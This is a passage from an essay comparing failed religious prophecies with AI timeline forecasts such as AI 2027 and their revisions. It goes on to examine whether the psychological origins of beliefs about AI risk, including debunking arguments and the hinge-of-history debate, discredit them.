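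Later groups did not fit it well either. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described a Pentecostal group that had prepared for a catastrophe. When it didn't come, most members kept their faith, but the group did not try to win converts. A Baha'i group studied in the 1980s lost members and enthusiasm after its prediction failed, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed dates reduced the Witnesses' efforts to recruit.

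Kelly thinks that because surviving groups are easier to find and study, scholars have overestimated how often movements survive. One influential review cited five groups as survivors. By Kelly's account, two of them fell apart immediately, one lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to another.

Not everyone agrees that this discredits the original study. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* quotes the historian Aaron Gulyas, who finds Kelly's focus on recruitment narrow and notes that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general. Gulyas also thinks the concept of cognitive dissonance holds up even if this study is flawed. Kelly answers the first point with the book's own standard. By that standard, disappointed Millerites would be expected to give up Miller's prophecy but not Christianity, so a continuing belief in aliens does not count as holding on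 to the failed prophecy.

Kelly's statement that Martin "recanted" is questionable, though. Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been picked up. Both remarks resemble the Adventists' reinterpretation more than an admission of error. Kelly also claims that the psychologists knew their conclusions were false, but his evidence for that is weaker than his evidence that they interfered.

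If Kelly is broadly right, failed prophecies more often shrink or end a movement than strengthen it, though a remnant can last and occasionally grow. Critics therefore can't assume that failed prophets normally double down. Defenders also can't distinguish AI forecasters from failed prophets by pointing out that some forecasters become less confident after a miss, because most of Martin's followers reacted in much the same way.

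### Chess, Shakespeare and human-level AI

Before Simon forecast in 1965 that machines would do any human work within twenty years, he and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That took until 1997. Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human, able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. Minsky later said he had been misquoted. Other researchers told the reporter that fifteen years was more likely, but that was also far too soon.

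Nobody systematically tracked how the predictions turned out, but confidence fell. By 1982 Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. The theory also changed. Today's leading systems are neural networks, whereas Simon and Minsky had put most of their hopes in programs that manipulate symbols according to rules. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published an influential critique of simple neural networks.

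A computer did eventually become the best chess player in the world, though later than Simon and Newell predicted. This counts against the objection a sceptic could make, that people kept the conclusion while changing the theory behind it, as they did when fears of nuclear war moved from explosions to fallout to soot.

Other people expected too little of AI. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone, because playing that well would require general intelligence. The machine that beat the world champion in 1997 could only play chess. In 2023, Hofstadter said that AI's progress had shaken his core beliefs.

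*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, is the best-known attempt to assess such forecasts. It uses a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Over a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and from earlier predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found no support for it.

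A date about twenty years away is close enough to seem important, but nobody can check it soon. The study is therefore a good reason to distrust an expert who offers only a date. But it probably makes past forecasters look more excitable than they were, because someone who expects human-level AI in three hundred years is unlikely to publish an article saying so.

### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel collected examples of Yudkowsky's past forecasts to question how much weight people should give his high estimates of the risk from AI. One was the failed nanotechnology forecast he made around the age of twenty. In another, from about 2001, Yudkowsky thought his small institute could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he argued that a small team might suddenly produce an AI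 that outstripped the rest of the world. So far the most capable systems have come from large companies with enormous computing power, and several of these companies are close rivals.

Garfinkel saw a pattern of dramatic and overconfident predictions by Yudkowsky. But he admitted that he had cherry-picked the examples, mostly using the ones that came to mind first. He later wrote that he had not done enough to support his conclusion about how far to defer to Yudkowsky. He still thought it had been unreasonable in the 2000s to be very confident of a sudden takeoff, because the arguments for one had significant gaps.

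One critic replied that anyone who says original things will have a mixed record, and that most other researchers have no comparable list of errors because they made no bold claims early on. The critic agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought people should use his work to decide which ideas to take seriously, not to get exact probabilities. Garfinkel answered that the probability now matters a lot, since a 5% risk of everyone dying soon calls for different decisions from a 99% risk.

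People also disagreed about whether to hold such youthful forecasts against anyone. Some compared the nanotechnology prediction to a bad school essay. Garfinkel thought it was more relevant than that because Yudkowsky had founded an organisation and spent years trying to avert such a disaster, and because his present warning is so similar.

Yudkowsky did change his theory. In a series of essays in 2008, he described his early mistakes, chiefly the belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically be moral. That belief had made him want to build one as fast as possible, and giving it up turned him from a promoter of superintelligence into its best-known opponent. This was a much larger change than moving a predicted date, but he still believed that some technology would soon transform or destroy the world.

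### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo had a good forecasting record before *AI 2027*. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as reading like a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, helped write *AI 2027*, so he was not a neutral judge. But OpenAI was also impressed enough to hire Kokotajlo.

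In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described month by month how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. They wrote that their goal was predictive accuracy. They considered 2027 the most likely year, though all their medians were later. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and Alexander suggested that readers treat the story as a faster-than-expected scenario, at about the 80th percentile for speed.

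The forecasts have changed repeatedly since then. The table's entries up to January 2026 give median dates for AI as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. Later entries concern narrower milestones.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland, a co-author | What changed their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | For Lifland, corrections to their model and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down |
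| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario, and early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Further work on the new model |
| April 2026 | AI that replaces a company's programmers: mid-2028, was late 2029 | A similar shift | Faster growth in the length of tasks AI can do |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New estimates based on coding speed and company revenue |
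| November 2026 | AI that replaces a company's researchers: likely in 2027 | The same | METR's findings at Anthropic |

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the earlier changes, which were much larger. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from around 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, and Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025.

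The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the AI Futures Project had moved its forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. The group objected that several reports had exaggerated the change by comparing its old most likely year with a new median. Kokotajlo's median date still moved later by about two and a half years in nine months, roughly three times the time that had passed.

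Three months later, the forecast dates started to move earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons, including that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo. He now thought an AI able to do year-long tasks would be enough to replace a company's programmers, rather than the three-year tasks he had previously required. This change in how he interpreted the measurements would have made his forecast earlier even if the trend had stayed the same.

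### How *AI 2027* scored

The group also graded its predictions while the main event was still ahead. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable quantities were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. They had predicted that by mid-2025 the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, but it scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. Most of the descriptive predictions seemed to be on schedule, including the prediction that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable.

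The grades depend a good deal on the method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo considered that a worse measure and used the lower figure. They also admitted an error in a graph published with the scenario. Progress on METR's coding tasks was at 66% of the pace shown in the graph, but at 104% of the pace their model implied after the correction.

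By August the group put the overall pace at 70–90%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) names public attention to AI as the largest numerical miss. In the scenario, China's government also consolidates the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently hasn't happened. The August grading left out some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, and this may have raised the result.

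*AI 2027 Tracker*, by someone unconnected with the group, also grades the predictions, giving each a status such as "ahead" or "behind" and listing the evidence on both sides. It is not fully independent of the group's own grading, which it uses as one of its reference points. A critical article in the newsletter Second Thoughts highlighted a score of 17% for how fast AI's contribution to software research was growing. One of the forecasters replied that the score was so low mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was contributing in early 2025.

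In November the error was in the opposite direction. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up its own development about five months ahead of the scenario, although their model had given so large an effect a very low probability. They listed several possible explanations but could not choose between them. For their new forecast, they kept the model but discarded the simulated futures that did not match METR's findings. This gave a median date of February 2027 for an AI that could replace a company's researchers, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They had published their previous forecast less than three months earlier, which is a good reason to treat this one with caution.

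Many other forecasters moved their dates at the same time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. It also notes that many people are sceptical. These forecasters were mostly reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report.

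### Predicting too much and too little

Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that by August 2025 models would succeed half the time at tasks that take people eight hours. Models fell short of that, and he revised his views in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). In 2026 he was surprised in the other direction, when METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was well above what he had expected.

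Forecasts about AI have often been too low since early 2025. Todd forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, by the end of 2026, but it had already scored 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* put its largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

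Todd found that only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and not by much. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. But the errors vary by question. In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI helped to analyse, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, but the best model scored 81%. The State of AI Report, which mostly predicts events in the industry, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025.

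### The same questions for prophets and forecasters

| Predictions | Recorded in advance? | Who scored them? | Did confidence fall? | What changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller's followers | Yes, to the day | Everyone, including the leaders | For many, but a minority held on | The date, then the event |
| Martin's group | Yes, to the day | The members, the press and the psychologists | Yes, within weeks by Kelly's account | A message cancelled the flood, then the group dissolved |
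| Simon and Minsky | Yes, though Minsky disputed one quotation | Later historians and critics | For Minsky, yes | The field's methods |
| Yudkowsky's early forecasts | Yes | Yudkowsky in part, then Garfinkel | In particular dates, but not in the danger | The theory, and the technology he feared most |
| *AI 2027* | Yes, with numbers | Its authors and several outsiders | It fell in 2025 and rose in 2026 | The dates and parts of the model |

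Miller's followers and Martin made more precise predictions than *AI 2027*, so putting a prediction on record does not distinguish AI forecasters from prophets. The predictions differ more in how they can be scored. *AI 2027* predicted test scores and revenues along the way, so its authors could see within ten months that events were running behind the scenario. Miller's prophecy included no similar intermediate steps to measure. This is an advantage over religious prophecy, but *The Limits to Growth* also made intermediate predictions, which other people have checked.

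AI forecasters have sometimes predicted too little progress, an error with no obvious counterpart among the Millerites. If the forecasters simply wanted the great event to be close, they should nearly always have expected too much. Their mixed record suggests that they are responding to evidence, if not always well. This doesn't show that their larger claims are right, because someone can underestimate next year's test scores and still overestimate what AI will do to the world.

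The revisions have not changed those larger claims. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. So far AI has had no large effect on employment or economic output, as Todd and most other forecasters expected at this stage. That decade ends in 2035, and if the impact hasn't come by then, extending the deadline would be a much weaker response than explaining what was wrong with the theory. Miller admitted that he had the date wrong but continued to expect Christ's return until he died in 1849.

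## Whether resemblance or psychological origin discredits an argument

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have moved their dates several times but still believe that AI will soon transform the world. A critic could say they persist because people like to think they live at a turning point, or because superintelligence gives atheists an apocalypse of their own. Either explanation may be correct, but the reason someone came to believe a claim is usually weak evidence about whether it is true. Such explanations are tempting because they seem to settle the question without any study of computers.

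### The genetic fallacy

Marx may have had hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing, and this has been proposed as the source of his views on alienation. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, argues that even if the medical theory is right, anyone rejecting those views must still find flaws in Marx's reasons. Treating the cause of a belief as a reason against it is the genetic fallacy. Jong and Visala, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, describe this mistake as confusing the context of discovery (how people arrived at an idea) with the context of justification (what supports it).

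An argument's resemblance to failed prophecies does not by itself discredit it, any more than its psychological origin does. An inflamed appendix is just as dangerous if the surgeon's warning follows the same pattern as a prophecy of apocalypse. Resemblance can matter indirectly, by placing a claim in a class with a poor record, but the evidence against the claim is then that record rather than the resemblance.

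The cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and supports it. METR's measurements could likewise both cause someone to worry about AI and support that worry, so merely showing that something caused a belief is not a criticism of it.

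### When the origin of a belief matters

Someone who decides what to believe by tossing a coin has no justification for the belief, because the toss has no connection with the truth. Kahane uses this case to introduce debunking arguments, which have two premises:

1. Some process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That process does not track the truth.

If both are true, the belief is unjustified. Most such processes are less random than a coin toss. Kahane's example is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would admire the opposite just as much.

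The first premise is harder to establish than it looks, since every belief has some irrelevant causes. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but that is no objection to the theory of relativity. The premise holds only if the irrelevant process explains the belief so completely that nothing that tracks the truth contributes to it. People also sometimes acquire a belief for a bad reason and later find good reasons to keep it. Someone might start worrying about AI because of *The Terminator* and still be worried ten years later because of what she has learned about training neural networks. Kahane distinguishes this from rationalisation, in which the original motive also distorts the search for reasons.

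A debunking argument succeeds only if the cause of the belief is unrelated to whether it is true and no independent support remains. Even then, it shows only that the belief is unjustified, not that it is false. It can also apply to both sides of a dispute. An AI executive might think AI is safe because he owns shares in his company, while a campaigner might think it is deadly because her friends think so.

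People can seldom trace their beliefs well enough to know whether these conditions hold. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, asks what they should do if they only suspect that the conditions hold. She starts with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements that depend on facts about the world. Those trained at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen considered the two universities equally good, so he had reason to think the mistake might be his.

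In Vavova's clearest case, an imaginary experiment, a volunteer studies some data and becomes convinced that pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill old people. The experimenters then tell her that hidden images in a video primed half the volunteers to read the data that way, and refuse to say which half. She can't argue that she must have escaped the priming because pet therapy works, since that assumes the very thing in doubt. The experimenters could have been primed too, but they have no evidence that they were.

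Vavova argues that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason to think they are mistaken, where that reason doesn't depend on the belief itself or the arguments for it. Because the mere possibility of error is not enough, this rule answers White's worry that people who had to prove their own reliability independently would end up doubting everything. Vavova also rejects White's suspicion that irrelevant influences trouble people only because they reveal disagreement, since people who had all been brainwashed by the same dictator would have cause for concern even if nobody dissented. For the same reason, agreement within a close-knit group of AI forecasters, or of sceptics, offers little reassurance.

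By Vavova's rule, a Christian upbringing is a poor reason to doubt someone's fear of AI, since many people with the same upbringing are unafraid. There is better reason to doubt the fear if the person took their estimate of the risk from a few admired writers and never examined how those writers reached it.

### MacAskill's suspicion

MacAskill calls the hinge claim "fishy" as well as improbable, and his comparison with a pack of cards in perfect sequence shows how strong such a suspicion can be. A shuffled pack can come out in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ equally likely orders. If a dealer forgets to shuffle a new pack one time in a million, a pack found in perfect sequence is about 10⁶² times as likely to be unshuffled as to have been shuffled into that order.

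The corresponding explanation for a belief in the hinge of history is bad reasoning. Suppose that the chance of being among the most influential people is 1 in 100 million, MacAskill's more generous figure, and that people in that position always realise it. If bad reasoning leads one person in a thousand to the same belief, mistaken believers will outnumber correct ones by about 100,000 to 1.

MacAskill suggested two sources of bad reasoning. One is salience, meaning that people notice present events more easily than distant ones, and the other is confirmation bias, meaning that they collect arguments for conclusions they already hold. His example of salience was Li Si's advice to the king of Qin. He also pointed to people's poor record of judging which events will matter historically, and concluded that the evidence for the hinge claim was "almost certainly a false positive".

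Salience would explain why people in any century might think their own time is special, but not why so many now single out AI rather than nuclear weapons or climate change. Confirmation bias affects sceptics as well. Neither bias fully debunks the belief, because MacAskill doesn't show that these biases rule out good evidence for it. His suspicion relies heavily on the very low starting probability that this era is decisive, which makes even a small rate of bad reasoning enough to account for most believers.

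### Mogensen's reply about the starting probability

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, argues that MacAskill's starting probability is low because his definition of the claim assumes that an astronomical number of people will live in the future. But many people who call this era decisive fear that the future will contain hardly anyone. Mogensen points out that if we knew MacAskill's version to be true, preventing extinction this century would not be urgent, because humanity would be certain to survive for a very long time.

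Mogensen instead allows for uncertainty about how many people are still to come. If that number is N million, the chance that a given person is among the million most influential is 1/N. When N is uncertain, the starting probability is the average of 1/N over the possibilities, E(1/N). This can be enormously larger than 1/E(N), the result of averaging N first.

If the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, N is 7,700. A 10% chance of that would by itself contribute 0.1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, however large the population might be otherwise. Mogensen's figure is thirteen orders of magnitude greater than the 1 in a million trillion that MacAskill had given for a future of a trillion trillion people.

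A chance of 1 in 77,000 is still small, but it applies to individuals, while the pivotality claim is about a period. If people now alive caused human extinction, they would have settled the future whether or not any one of them had much influence. The claim's starting probability is therefore at least as high as the probability that people in this period cause extinction. That probability is still the main point in dispute, so Mogensen's correction makes the evidence about AI matter more but doesn't show that the danger is great.

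The correction matters much less for value lock-in. If a permanent regime governed trillions of people, N would be huge and 1/N tiny. Someone who expects lock-in without extinction still has to overcome a starting probability close to MacAskill's, or explain why that starting point is wrong.

Mogensen also points out that MacAskill accepts a similarly surprising claim, that people today can do more good than anyone before them because they know more. MacAskill supports this with historical examples, such as the belief among educated Europeans in 1600 that witches could summon storms. But at least 100 billion people have lived so far, so by MacAskill's own method the chance of being among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000. If historical examples can outweigh odds that low, a low starting probability is not a reason to dismiss informal arguments altogether. This does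 not remove the suspicion of bias, which Mogensen's paper does not discuss.

### How much psychological appeal matters

An appealing argument can be sound, but its appeal makes being persuaded by it weaker evidence that its conclusion is true. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 1% chance of being true before she hears an argument for it, and the argument would persuade her 90% of the time if the claim were true and 30% of the time if it were false. Out of 1,000 such claims, she would be persuaded of nine of the ten true ones and 297 of the 990 false ones. She would be right in only nine of those 306 cases, so being persuaded should raise her estimate to only about 3%.

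If false claims persuaded her only 3% of the time, she would be right in nine cases out of about 39, or 23%. The last column of the table adds an independent measurement that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

| Chance of being persuaded if the claim is false | Bayes factor of being persuaded | Probability after being persuaded | Probability after the measurement as well |
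|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1% | 9% |
| 30% | 3 | 3% | 23% |
| 3% | 30 | 23% | 75% |

An argument's appeal affects how much a listener's conviction counts as evidence, but the measurement multiplies the odds by ten in every row of the table. METR would have found the same rate of progress at Anthropic even if everyone had thought the subject boring.

But the measurement has to be independent of the argument. If the argument persuaded her partly by citing the measurement, she would be counting it twice. An argument's appeal can also affect which results people look for and publish, even if it cannot change the results themselves. A measurement of how fast AI is improving will have a Bayes factor far below ten for the claim that AI's effects will be permanent.

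### Who expects the world to end

Nobody has measured how often people would accept arguments about AI if those arguments were false, but surveys show that many people are ready to believe in some kind of apocalypse. Billet, White and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada for *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*. Nearly a third of the 1,409 people in the American sample thought the world would end within their lifetime, according to UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*.

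The researchers asked when respondents thought the end would come, whether humans or a divine power would cause it, how much control they personally had, and whether they feared or welcomed it. In the American sample, people who thought the end was near and that humans would cause it saw greater danger in economic, environmental, political and technological threats and were more supportive of drastic action against them. Petrova (2026) writes in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that such beliefs shape how people react to threats, including AI.

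A general expectation of doom may make people overestimate particular risks, or learning about particular risks may lead people to expect the end of the world. A correlation in a survey doesn't show which belief came first, so it doesn't establish the first premise of a debunking argument. The survey's respondents were members of the public, few of whom would have studied AI, and a forecaster's estimate may have different causes.

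Billet told DW that people can tolerate distressing threats if they believe they have a personal role in the apocalypse and that a utopia will follow. Some alignment researchers could fit this description, since they hope to help bring about a flourishing future. It fits less well with people who expect AI to kill everyone whatever they do, since they see no such role for themselves and expect no utopia.

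People may also say that the end is near without quite believing it. In a 2012 Ipsos poll that Levy discusses, one in seven people worldwide said the end was near, and some named that December, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar ended. Few seem to have acted on the prediction, for example by taking out large loans they didn't expect to repay. Levy suspects that some people enjoy such predictions more than they fear them, and contrasts them with climate scientists, who take trouble to gather evidence. Researchers who have changed careers because of AI also seem to mean what they say. But sincere people can be wrong, as Laughead was in giving up a great deal because of the flood that Martin predicted.

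### Reasons people might dismiss a real danger

Psychology can also explain why people would ignore a catastrophe that was really coming. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) writes that many people who live on flood plains refuse flood insurance even when the government heavily subsidises it. They treat the worst flood they have recently experienced as the worst that can happen. Dams can increase the danger by preventing the small floods that would keep people cautious. Large floods then do so much more damage that the average yearly loss rises. Yudkowsky thinks people may similarly underestimate the probability of human extinction, since nobody has experienced it.

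Yudkowsky also describes an experiment in which smoke came into a room from under a door. Of the people who were alone, 75% left to report it. Only 10% did when they were with two people who were secretly working for the experimenters and ignored the smoke. When people are uncertain, they look to see whether others are alarmed, and if everyone does this calmly, they can all conclude that nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky suggests that this is one reason more people do not act on warnings of extinction.

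Yudkowsky's third suggestion is that the phrase "end of the world" makes people think of myths and films, so they can discuss extinction calmly even though a proposal to destroy Paris would horrify them. He offers this as a personal observation, not an experimental result.

These studies show that people can ignore a danger, but the researchers knew that the floods and smoke were real. People who ignore a warning about AI might be making the same mistake, or they might be right. The same paper describes errors that would make people too alarmed. In one study, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland together with a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and another group estimated the probability of the break alone. The first group's estimate was higher, but two events together cannot be more probable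 than one of them alone. Vivid detail can make a story more believable while making it less probable, and *AI 2027* has a great deal of detail.

Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that for any bias someone proposes, an opponent can propose the opposite one. Anyone who wants to correct for a bias therefore has to show that it is the stronger of the two. Nobody has done this for AI, and which bias is stronger probably varies from person to person. Someone who has spent ten years warning about AI probably needs a different correction from someone who has never used it.

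Even if the two biases were equally strong, they would not cancel out. Suppose the listener who accepts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones also has a habit of dismissing catastrophes, which cuts those rates to 30% and 10%. Her belief is still only weak evidence, with a Bayes factor of 3, and her doubt has become much less informative. Before, if she remained unpersuaded, a claim's probability fell from 1% to about 0.14%. Now it falls only to about 0.8%.

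Yudkowsky warns that knowing about biases can make people worse at reasoning if they look for them only in their opponents. He cites a study of political arguments in which the best-informed students were the most prone to bias, because they knew more ways to attack evidence they disliked. He advises finding an opponent's factual errors before explaining them psychologically, and sees little point in the psychology if there are none.

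### Which steps need extra checking

A belief's suspicious origin can be a reason to investigate it without being a reason to abandon it. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls such situations "gray cases". The resemblance between claims about AI and failed prophecies is probably a gray case for most people, because it suggests a way the claims could be wrong but doesn't show that they are.

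The extra checking is most useful for steps in the argument that also appear in failed prophecies and are supported mainly by sounding convincing. The claim that AI is improving quickly needs little checking, since researchers measure the improvement in several ways. The claim that the decisive moment is near needs more, and one way to check it is to make dated forecasts and score them. The claim that the outcome will be permanent needs the most, since it has the least evidence. A claim that only one company or group can be trusted with powerful AI also deserves suspicion, particularly when a member of that group makes it.

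People could reduce the story's influence by checking each step of the argument apart from it. Historians could estimate how long constitutions have lasted under different kinds of enforcement without being told that the question concerns AI. Engineers could test whether copies of a program can reliably detect changes in one another without considering how a dictator might use them. Someone would still have to apply the results to AI, but the people producing them would have less reason to favour a dramatic answer.

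The probabilities of the steps also have to be combined correctly. Yudkowsky reports that people overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen. If a route to lock-in requires seven steps, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the route has only a 48% chance of succeeding. But people also underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. If seven independent routes each had a 10% chance, there would be a 52% chance that at least one succeeds. Routes that depend on the same unbuilt technology are not independent, though, and would tend to fail together.
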